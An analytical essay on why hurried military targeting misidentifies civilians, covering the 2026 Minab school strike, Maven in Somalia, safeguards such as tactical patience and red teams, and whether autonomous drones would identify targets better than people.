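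Israel's military said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. By 11 March, they had hit about 8,900 targets between them. For that many targets, 2,000 hours would average about 13 minutes each and 9,000 hours about an hour, including the time needed to find and document each target. Some of those targets must have been found after the war began, so the real averages were probably higher.

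More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look outside the file. The public evidence in this case was unusually good, with painted walls and a football pitch visible from above. Ten extra minutes would have been much less useful for a warehouse that had quietly changed owners.

Somebody could have asked for that search at several stages of the approval procedure. Normally, legal advisers review a proposed target and a commander of three-star rank or higher approves it. It is unclear who approved the school as a target. But if everyone in the chain worked from the same database entry, many signatures would be little evidence that anyone checked the building thoroughly.

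### What officials have found so far

OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a preliminary US assessment found the US at fault within two weeks. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command kept it.

After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant images and intelligence in detail. Cohen's sources said in July that leaders had not ordered such a review for Minab, and one of them thought the Pentagon was in "damage control". A US official disagreed, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the agency's review and that the delay came from the need to examine the failures further.

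In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. They do not seem to have released them since. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That judgement depends partly on what the law requires of people who verify targets. The mission's findings deal with the attack and its victims, so they can't show which officer saw which warning or how long anyone spent on the file.

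### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One badly checked target cannot show whether faster targeting harms more civilians overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked for evidence in an earlier campaign, using the group's records of alleged US strikes in Somalia. Shabibi compared the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Project Maven's computer-vision models reached an airbase in the country, according to Manson's book. The Intercept published the work with Airwars, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures.

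| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike. An organisation that attacks more than twice as often can expect more civilian deaths even if its people identify targets as accurately as before.

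The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), may be partly due to chance. Random variation could quite easily produce a gap of that size even if the true risk had not changed.

The rules changed too when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017. The designation loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk in each one, with or without AI.

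The new rules came into force more than eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" column mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. Comparing only the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the two years that followed would show Maven's effect somewhat more fairly, though those months might include too few strikes to learn much from.

The casualty counts are also disputed. Airwars collects reports of civilian deaths and gives minimum figures. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of attacks in Somalia. Airwars' totals are much more plausible, but if local people or journalists became more likely to report deaths after 2017, part of the rise would come from better reporting.

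The biggest gap in the evidence is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so Maven may have contributed to most of the later strikes or to very few. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Developers had trained the models on drone footage from Somalia, so the models may have worked better there. If they did not, crews may have ignored them, and then Maven can hardly explain the deaths.

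Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven failed to reduce harm, because deaths under the looser rules might have risen even further without it. The Somali data also don't support Palantir's claim that its technology helps to protect civilians.

Detection software can also give people more decisions to make even when it identifies objects correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software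 had correctly found a vehicle, and people had to decide during the raid who was in it.

To separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. They would also need records of cases in which crews looked at something Maven had marked and decided not to attack. The Pentagon presumably has some of these records but has not released them.

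## What can protect human judgement when time is short?

A safeguard has to suit the mistake it is meant to prevent. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado might have spared it by waiting a little longer, but waiting would not have saved the school at Minab, because its file would have been just as wrong an hour later. Every safeguard also has a drawback, and sometimes it takes up time that a hurried crew doesn't have.

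| Measure | Mistake it could prevent | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting when the threat permits | Attacking on weak evidence | Less harm from air strikes in Afghanistan, where other things also changed | The target may escape or attack |
| Criteria and no-strike lists | Hitting a known protected site | Accident investigations | Upkeep |
| A person assigned to disagree | Confirmation bias | Mixed results from civilian experiments | Staff, sometimes delay |
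| Compulsory re-checking | Relying on old intelligence | A hospital trial of a similar rule | Delay to valid attacks |
| Team training | Misreported or unshared information | Navy simulations | Training days |
| Gaze training | Looking in the wrong place | One experiment with 60 cadets | 90 minutes each |
| Displays of rival explanations | Approving the only option shown | Few tests, mixed results | Reading time |

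### Waiting in Afghanistan

Tactical patience is the US military's term for holding fire, when the threat allows, to see what a suspect does next. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a directive that encouraged troops to look for alternatives to air strikes. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a partly declassified US study, found that attacks from the air killed or wounded about half as many civilians in the first six months of 2010 as in the same months of 2009, even though the coalition had more troops in the country. The number fell by 73 per cent for aeroplanes but by only 30 per cent for helicopters, mainly because of the Uruzgan strike.

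McChrystal's directive added little to earlier ones. According to the study, the change happened because he kept asking about civilian casualties, so his subordinates did too.

Shootings at checkpoints and other direct fire harmed more civilians than before. The coalition's overall toll stayed roughly level, falling only relative to the number of troops and the amount of fighting. The directive dealt mainly with air strikes, and soldiers at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether a car is a threat. But some of those shootings also involved avoidable haste. Of 43 checkpoint and convoy incidents in early 2010, only four began with someone clearly showing hostile intent. In one case, soldiers signalled to traffic to stop so they could cross a road. One driver kept going, and the soldiers escalated until they had killed or wounded a civilian. They could have let the car pass and then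 crossed.

Equipment can give soldiers some of the time they need to be patient. In Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), Lewis, who compared drone and jet strikes, recommended better optics and warning devices such as flares and dazzling lasers. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so a soldier who can warn the driver at 300 metres instead of 100 gains roughly 14 seconds to see how the driver responds.

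Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, argues that restraint did not increase soldiers' deaths, although critics had expected it to. Civilian deaths caused by the NATO-led force fell by 69 per cent by 2012. The adjusted rate of troop deaths in ground fighting was 7 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2006, but it should have risen if the rules had left troops without the air support they needed.

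Comparing those two years leaves out a sharp rise in troop deaths that began in 2009, the year of McChrystal's directive. Kolenda thinks the most likely cause was newly arrived US units fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. That is plausible, but he had advised the commanders who made the rules, and the figures cannot separate the effect of this fighting from that of the directive. Between 2010 and 2012, civilian deaths from international forces fell by 41 per cent and US deaths per deployed soldier in ground fighting fell by 22 per cent. During that period General David Petraeus, McChrystal's successor, tightened the rule on checking for civilians but also removed restrictions that junior commanders had added. The data make a large, lasting rise in losses unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one.

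Many soldiers worried more that air support would come too late than that it would not come at all. After a firefight at Ganjgal in September 2009, troops blamed the directive for a lack of air support, but investigators found that communications had broken down at the unit's higher headquarters. The directive permitted air support in such a case.

However, extra layers of approval caused delay and did not always improve the decision. During one attack on a compound, the air controller had dropped several 500-pound bombs without getting the result he wanted, so he asked for a 2,000-pound one. The request caused excitement at headquarters, where an officer who had not been following the fight closely thought this was too aggressive and told him to use another 500-pound bomb.

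*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* also notes that units had to report civilian casualties but not the occasions when they avoided them by holding fire. Commanders seldom rewarded such restraint because they expected it of their soldiers. The study suggested medals for troops who took personal risks to protect civilians. Records of decisions to hold fire would also have shown how often waiting revealed a harmless person and how often it gave an enemy time to attack.

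### Settling questions in advance

A crew can save time in a crisis if someone has already decided which places it must not attack and what would count as evidence of a threat. This preparation helps only if it reaches the crew. The gunship crew that attacked the hospital in Kunduz had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, according to General John Campbell's 2015 account of the US investigation. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the target's coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

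Software can compare two sets of coordinates almost instantly, so this check need not take any of the crew's time. The check protects only places on the list, and it is much less useful for people on the move, such as the World Central Kitchen convoy.

Criteria set in advance can also contain a mistake. The standing order to label aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" gave US crews one less decision to make, but made it easier for the crew of the *Vincennes* to see an airliner as a threat.

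Some US units surveyed buildings across their area beforehand, so that aircraft could strike quickly with less risk to people nearby. The surveys gave exact locations but could not show who would be inside on a particular day. One unit in Afghanistan checked by having village elders telephone the owners of a compound before an attack. The owners said that they had left the day before and that the Taliban had taken it over. The call took a few minutes and provided evidence that a camera could not, but it also risked warning the enemy.

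### A person assigned to disagree

After reviewing the Kabul strike, Said recommended that strike cells include someone whose job is to question the identification, even when the cell is working quickly.

Experiments suggest that appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a group's decision helps, but less than real disagreement does. The psychologists Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied groups that could ask for more information after making a provisional business decision (*Productive conflict in group decision making*, 2002). Groups whose members all agreed mostly chose articles that supported their decision. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this bias, but not as much as including someone who really disagreed. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people facing a role-played dissenter tended to think of more arguments for their original position.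 Nobody in these experiments was under attack, and a military challenger may outrank or work for the person they are challenging.

A challenger with separate information may therefore be more useful than one who has only been told to object. One US task force in Afghanistan brought officials from the Afghan defence and interior ministries and the intelligence service into its headquarters, where they vetted targets and could stop operations against sensitive ones. More generally, over four months in 2010, operations by coalition troops alone were about three times as likely to harm civilians as their operations with Afghan forces. Afghan soldiers could speak to residents and make sense of behaviour that foreigners found suspicious. But the coalition may have taken Afghan partners on easier operations, so the partnership may not explain the whole difference.

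Aircrews also began to challenge ground commanders after McChrystal's directive. Some asked the commander whether anyone had seen a child, or asked for the initials of the person vouching for the identification. Some ground troops resented this as interference with the commander's authority.

A challenge that interrupts the work has to catch many mistakes to be worthwhile. In the drift diffusion example, the hurried operator took about a third of the patient operator's time but made nearly four times as many mistakes. If a discussion used up the time saved, it would have to catch about three-quarters of the hurried operator's mistakes just to match the patient operator's accuracy. A challenger who examines other evidence while the operator works costs a salary but avoids most of this problem.

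### Making people re-check old intelligence

Commanders bypassed the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, so a stronger safeguard would take an outdated entry off the list until somebody had checked it. Hospitals have tried something similar. Doctors override many of the warnings that prescribing software gives them, and Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that was much harder to override. It appeared when a doctor tried to combine the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Doctors did not go ahead with the combination after 57 per cent of these alerts, compared with 14 per cent under the usual practice. But Strom's team ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

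A similar rule for targets would make most sense for fixed buildings on a list drawn up before a war, where a day's delay seldom matters much. Staff who cannot check everything could begin with sites in towns and entries that have gone longest without a new image. The rule would also have to require new evidence, such as a recent satellite picture, or a hurried reviewer could change the date on the old file.

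### Training crews and training eyes

The *Vincennes* shootdown prompted the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its psychologists spent much of the 1990s studying air-defence teams in simulated attacks, and Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected the results in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998).

Some teams were trained to change how they communicated as pressure rose. Members passed on information before colleagues asked for it, and leaders gave short, regular summaries of what they thought was happening. These teams did better in simulations than teams without the training. A spoken summary takes a few seconds and gives the rest of the team a chance to notice if the leader is mistaken.

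Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson also trained officers to challenge their own conclusions. They asked officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown their assessment to be wrong, and to explain how that could be. Officers who practised this noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more explanations for it. Because the exercise took time, the team taught officers to apply a quick test first. They were to question their assessment only if the delay was acceptable, a mistake would be serious and the situation was unusual in some way.

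TADMUS has better evidence than most of the measures here because it tested military crews on a task much like the real one. Its tests could not show how many accidents the training would prevent at sea. Crews also have to keep practising together. More than 25 years later, investigators found that too little joint training and too few challenges to decisions contributed to the *Gettysburg* accident.

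Training can also change where people look. For *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Heusler and Sutter gave 35 German police cadets 90 minutes of instruction and practice in watching a suspect's hands and hips. Another 25 spent the same time on ordinary firearms training, which emphasised speed and precision. Before and after training, both groups faced life-sized videos of a man who drew either a pistol or something harmless, such as a wallet, and they fired live ammunition at the screen.

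Both groups initially got 67 to 68 per cent of their decisions right. Afterwards, the gaze-trained cadets got 96 per cent right and the others 88 per cent. The extra benefit of gaze training was in recognising real attackers. All 35 gaze-trained cadets shot the armed man, including 12 who had not done so before. The two groups' improvement did not differ significantly when the man was unarmed.

The result is therefore little evidence that gaze training protects innocent people better than ordinary training does. The training's effect in encounters with armed attackers could still matter, because an officer who trusts himself to spot a gun in time may be more willing to wait. But each cadet made only two scored decisions before the training and two after it, and the second test was on the same day. Both groups may have improved partly because they had seen the test before. Drone crews could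 also learn where to look in an image, but that would not help them see a child hidden under a roof.

### When can experts trust their first impression?

The psychologist Gary Klein would object that many of these safeguards slow down the people who least need them. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed experienced US fire commanders about difficult decisions. In about four-fifths of cases, the commanders had not compared options. They recognised the fire as a familiar type, thought of something that usually worked, imagined doing it and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. In the drift diffusion model, this experience would raise *v*, the rate at which a person gathers evidence, so an expert could decide quickly without accepting a lower standard of evidence.

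Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes an air-defence decision from the 1991 Gulf War. Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer *Gloucester*, saw a radar contact coming from the Kuwaiti coast. It looked much like the US jets that had been returning along the same route, but he felt almost at once that it was a missile. He had the ship shoot it down, and he was right, though he could not properly explain how he had known. Klein eventually concluded that the missile, flying lower than the jets, had emerged from the radar clutter farther from the coast than they did. Riley had watched so many jets that he noticed the difference without being able to say what it was.

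One correct guess proves little, since Riley would have been just as sure if the contact had been an American jet. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, later worked out the limits of Klein's argument. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop reliable intuitions only if their surroundings contain regular patterns and they have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

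Riley could learn from the regular pattern of the jets' daily return, and firefighters usually see within minutes whether the water is working. Someone who decides from a drone's video that a man digging by a road is planting a bomb has much less to learn from, because farmers also dig and fighters change their habits once they know what observers look for.

Feedback on strikes can be slow, partial or missing. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* found that troops in Afghanistan often could not inspect the place they had attacked, because of the terrain or because the Taliban lay in ambush for inspectors. Some units assumed they would learn of civilian casualties when residents brought the dead or injured to the base, but people who lived far away or feared the Taliban might never come. A crew that holds fire may also never learn who the person was.

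Simulators can provide the missing feedback, as the TADMUS exercises did, but trainees then learn whichever patterns the designers chose. If most unidentified aircraft in the exercises are hostile, crews will learn to expect the same at sea. Klein's argument is a good reason to trust an experienced operator's reading of a familiar radar track, but a much weaker reason to trust a quick judgement about a stranger's intentions.

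### Screens that show more than one explanation

Reviewers can also make mistakes because the software has shown them only one possibility. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is named after this problem and distinguishes it from automation bias, because the software has already filtered out the other plausible targets and the commander can only approve or reject what is left. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even if doing so takes longer.

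For a long truck leaving a barn, such a screen might list "missile launcher" and "timber lorry", with the evidence for each and the next observation that would distinguish them. An analyst could then make that observation instead of looking for more signs of a launcher.

Talbert also proposes that one person find the target and another authorise the attack. The software would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a judgement, and the person approving the strike would write one sentence explaining why this target meets the criteria now. Questioning a target would take no more clicks than approving it. Talbert accepts that these steps need time and staff, that they may be impractical when a crew has only seconds, and that people under pressure may treat the written reason as a formality.

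*The Triage Trap* reports no test of these ideas, but researchers have tested some related ones. TADMUS produced a prototype display that plotted an aircraft's recent movements and listed the evidence for and against its being a threat. Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues (1998) found that experienced officers using it in simulations spent less effort clarifying the situation, identified more of the important contacts early, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. The prototype combined several features, so the benefit may have come from the plots rather than the lists of evidence.

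Results are less encouraging for a method that intelligence agencies use, in which analysts fill in a grid of rival hypotheses and evidence. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested it on 50 intelligence analysts, and those who used the grid were no more accurate than those who did not. These analysts did not have an aircraft approaching them. The grid would be even less useful to a hurried crew in that situation, because it takes time to fill in.

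Making people give their own answer before they see a machine's has worked better. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that this and similar designs reduced reliance on wrong advice about the nutrients in meals, although people disliked the designs that helped most. Answering first does not always prevent errors, as the face matchers in Hua's experiment did so and still accepted some of the system's mistakes. Talbert's version would hide only the score, so an analyst would already have seen a yellow box around a building and could not give a fully independent first answer.

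### The US programme to reduce civilian harm

The Pentagon tried to put several of these measures into practice after the Kabul strike. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, published in August 2022, called for real-time maps of where civilians were and closer study of the risks before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). The plan addressed misidentification separately, calling for measures against confirmation bias and other cognitive biases in targeting. These included red teams, whose members challenge the assumptions behind a proposed target.

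In April 2023 the Pentagon appointed an official to oversee civilian protection, as Perez (2023) reported in *Pentagon taps official to oversee civilian protection in war zones*. That December it issued an instruction on civilian protection to the whole department, which Myers (2023) called "marching orders" in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had 40 staff by January 2025 and gave basic training to 212 people from military commands and other agencies.

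Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the programme against the advice of senior officers, Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. Part of it survived, although Allam describes it as having ended in 2025. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the centre was down to nine people by the end of that year and still had nine in July 2026. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, said it now had little or no influence on operations.

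In August 2026, Rose and Allam reported that criticism of the cuts might lead to a partial restoration. The following month, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting of a civilian protection group at NATO headquarters, although it had helped found the group (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm. They may be right, particularly about strikes planned days ahead, when a specialist has time to look for schools. But the centre had little time to show results, and we cannot tell from the number of deaths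 alone how many a red team would have prevented.

The centre has also scrapped its database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant may help nine people get through more cases, but without the records it will be harder to learn which kinds of identification tend to be wrong, and so to give crews the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition required.

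## Would machines identify targets better than hurried people?

Even with training and better screens, a hurried person still has to decide. A military could instead leave the final identification to an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has switched it on. Whether this would reduce misidentification depends on what the weapon has to recognise and how well the people it replaces would have identified the same targets.

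### The case for delegation

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made a well-known case for such weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He expected them to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot has no life to lose, so it can hold fire when the evidence is poor, even if the other side then shoots first. It doesn't panic or take revenge. Arkin also thought machines could avoid scenario fulfilment, and he used the *Vincennes* as his example of its effect on people.

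In the drift diffusion model, a machine's threshold and starting point stay where its programmers set them. If time runs out before the evidence reaches the threshold, the machine can hold its fire. A machine with the same threshold and view as the patient operator would not attack a larger share of civilians than that operator would, however short the deadline, but it would let some combatants go.

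The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), accuses critics of autonomous weapons of comparing machines with an idealised soldier, who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. In a hypothetical case from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The organisation thinks a soldier would recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend die, and the children are fifteen-year-old boys. This recruit might well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire by reflex.

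The experiments on fear partly support Heller. A machine would have its clearest advantage over a frightened person with a good view, like the Dutch police officers facing the pellet cannon. When the view is poor, a machine using the same camera as a person has no better picture than the person does.

Arkin's point about self-sacrifice also depends on who would die if the machine waited. An army can accept losing a small drone, but a ship's air-defence system protects several hundred sailors. The officers who set its firing threshold therefore have the same reason as the captain to fire early. On the *Vincennes*, a machine would have read the airliner's altitude correctly, but it might still have fired if its rule was to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings.

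People can also set the threshold for treating someone as a threat too low and keep it there. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that Ukraine, under pressure from Russian conduct, has updated its drone-training protocols to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. Software that followed such a rule would apply it to everyone it detected, even without the stress that affects people.

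### When the object does not settle the question

Heller disputes the argument, often made by critics, that a machine cannot tell a civilian from a fighter because it cannot understand intentions. Soldiers, Heller replies, seldom need to understand them either. Recognising a uniform only requires recognising an object. A soldier who raises his hands or waves a white flag has surrendered, whatever he is thinking, and a civilian who carries ammunition to the front line may be attacked for doing so. Heller also expects a machine to wait longer than a person before deciding that a surrender is a trick.

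In the toy-gun case, he concedes that if the guns look real and the mother never shouts a word like "toy" or "play", a soldier would be better than a machine at seeing that the children are playing.

That concession applies to more than an unusual game. One of the men who guarded the World Central Kitchen convoy probably did carry a gun. A machine that recognised rifles perfectly would have identified it correctly, but that would not have shown whose side he was on. In Kabul, a machine could have recognised a white Corolla and some containers, but not that the containers held water. The drone crews also failed in these cases, but a person could have telephoned someone who knew the convoy's route or looked up the car's owner, which a weapon with only a camera could not do.

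In Uruzgan a machine might have done better. The drone crew assumed that the passengers were hiding weapons. Software that had to detect a weapon before attacking could not have attacked on that assumption, though it might have mistaken something else for a rifle. But if the ground commander had been allowed to write the software's rule for attacking, he could have made it also count the intercepted messages and the passengers' apparent age and sex.

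Heller cites two systems as evidence that machines recognise objects well. One sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and the other recognises some types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. But accuracy on product photographs is poor evidence that a machine could identify a man half hidden by a wall at dusk. Critics could fairly object that Heller compares real soldiers with an idealised machine.

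### Drones over Ukraine

With most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, a pilot identifies the target and selects it on a screen. The software then steers the drone through the last part of its flight, where jamming often cuts the radio link. A Ukrainian pilot who uses the call sign Mex told Reuters that he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without this help. But the software can lose the target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, by the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

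Some Ukrainian drones do more of the identification themselves. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports that, according to the ministry, its mid-range models can detect targets automatically and tell decoys from real equipment. These drones fly more than 50 kilometres behind the front, where jamming can disrupt their navigation.

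In April 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews that neither side had a weapon that could navigate, find a target, choose it and strike on its own. Later reports have made that conclusion out of date.

In June, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that in about mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. According to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. If so, they hardly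 had to identify anyone, because whoever chose the area had already decided that everyone in it was an enemy.

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators sent the drone towards the station and left it to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

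Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators think no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and about six flew together without sending a radio signal. They carried small Nvidia computers whose unencrypted code showed what kinds of object the drones had learned to attack. The investigators work for one side in the war, but reporters saw the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model from photographs.

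These deaths are poor evidence that machines misidentify targets. People had trained the drone to look for the tanks and sent it to a petrol station, so it may have recognised them correctly. Better recognition does not help civilians when the people in charge choose civilian targets.

Ukraine is also testing drones that choose their own targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks, Meduza adds.

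### What developers say about identification

A drone that looks for its own target also has little time. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones in combat recognise targets from about 1 kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres, and from 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, 1 kilometre in 36 and 2 kilometres in 72. Software can examine many frames in that time, but at long range the target may be only a few pixels wide. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that detection then becomes much less reliable, and that nobody had solved all the problems of identification "cleanly".

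The battlefield also changes after the software is trained. A system trained on bare fields can make mistakes in snow. After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Russian crews put tyres and new coats of paint on their aircraft so that they would no longer match the stored images. A pilot can be told about such a change in a briefing. CSIS says AI can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but needs a constant supply of new data to keep up.

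Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty and that the next version will match the best pilots. He did not explain whether the 80 per cent is the software's score for each image or the share of its answers that are right.

Even a score that was accurate in testing can be wrong where the share of military vehicles is different. Suppose half the vehicles in a test are military, and 80 of every 100 vehicles with a score of 80 per cent really are military. In a town where only one vehicle in 20 is military, a vehicle that looks the same and gets the same score has only about a 17 per cent chance of being military. Developers can correct for this if they know the local share of military vehicles and keep that figure up to date, but a drone that has crossed from a trench line into a village may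 still be using the figure for the trench line.

None of these accounts contains a field error rate that allows a fair comparison between drones and people. CSIS says autonomous navigation makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, and EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* reports that the makers of one guidance module claim a two- to fourfold gain in effectiveness. These figures describe how often drones reach what they are aimed at, whether or not it is the right target.

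A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. That is evidence against the software of early 2026, but he gave no rate, and missing a military target is a different mistake from attacking a civilian vehicle. To compare pilots and software fairly, researchers would have to show both the same footage for the same length of time, include civilian vehicles, and count both kinds of mistake. Combat records may never allow this comparison, because a drone without a radio link may leave no video or operator's log, as Small Wars Journal points out.

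### The same fault in every copy

A machine and a person with the same average error rate might not be equally dangerous. Suppose 100 crews each examine one civilian car a day, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly attacking it. An army then replaces them with 100 drones that run the same program. The program makes no mistakes in ordinary weather, but in snow, which falls at random on two days in 100, it takes every car for a military vehicle. Both groups would wrongly attack an average of two cars a day, but the drones would attack all 100 cars on each snowy day and none on other days.

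| | 100 crews | 100 copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per day | 2 | 2 |
| On 98 days in 100 | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| On the other 2 days | Usually 6 or 7 | 100 |
| Average per day if two must agree on each car | 0.04 | 2 |

A second opinion nearly eliminates the crews' mistakes, leaving about one wrong attack every 25 days. Adding a second copy of the program doesn't help, because both copies fail in the same snow. Testing may also miss the fault, since a 30-day trial would have a 55 per cent chance of no snow, and without snow the drones would make no errors.

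Enemies can exploit a shared fault too. If a coat of paint makes one drone misidentify a target, it will probably work on the others. Faulty criteria in its software led a Patriot battery to shoot down a British jet in 2003, and another battery with the same software could have made the same mistake.

However, the example makes people look better than they are, because their errors are seldom independent. US ships in the Gulf in 1988 were all under orders to assume that aircraft from Iran were enemies, and everyone who reviewed the Minab strike may have relied on one old database entry. Real drones would not always fail together either, since each views its target from a different angle.

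A shared fault is also easier to stop. If somebody notices after the tenth wrong attack on a snowy day and grounds the other 90 drones, the average falls to 0.2 wrong attacks a day, a tenth of the crews' rate. Engineers can then correct every copy, which is quicker than retraining 100 crews. But the remaining drones can be stopped only if the attacks come one after another, somebody sees the results and the drones can still receive an order. Russia launched its drones at Zaporizhzhia in waves, and without antennas they could not receive an order after launch.

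### Judging before the operation

Both sides could accept a division of labour in which people decide in advance what may be attacked and machines act within those limits. Heller calls this "meaningful human certification", a term taken from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before the fighting, when they are less tired and frightened and can take their time, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon can find it at least as well as soldiers could.

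Burak Oktenli makes a related argument in *The Hour That Worked* (2026), a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. In June 2025, US B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on Iran's nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at Isfahan. Planners had settled the targets and weapons beforehand, and the crews carried out the plan in about 25 minutes. Oktenli contrasts this with the opening day of the 2026 war against Iran, when US forces hit the school at Minab. He concludes that human judgement belongs before an operation, with a point at which somebody has to confirm that the data are still correct.

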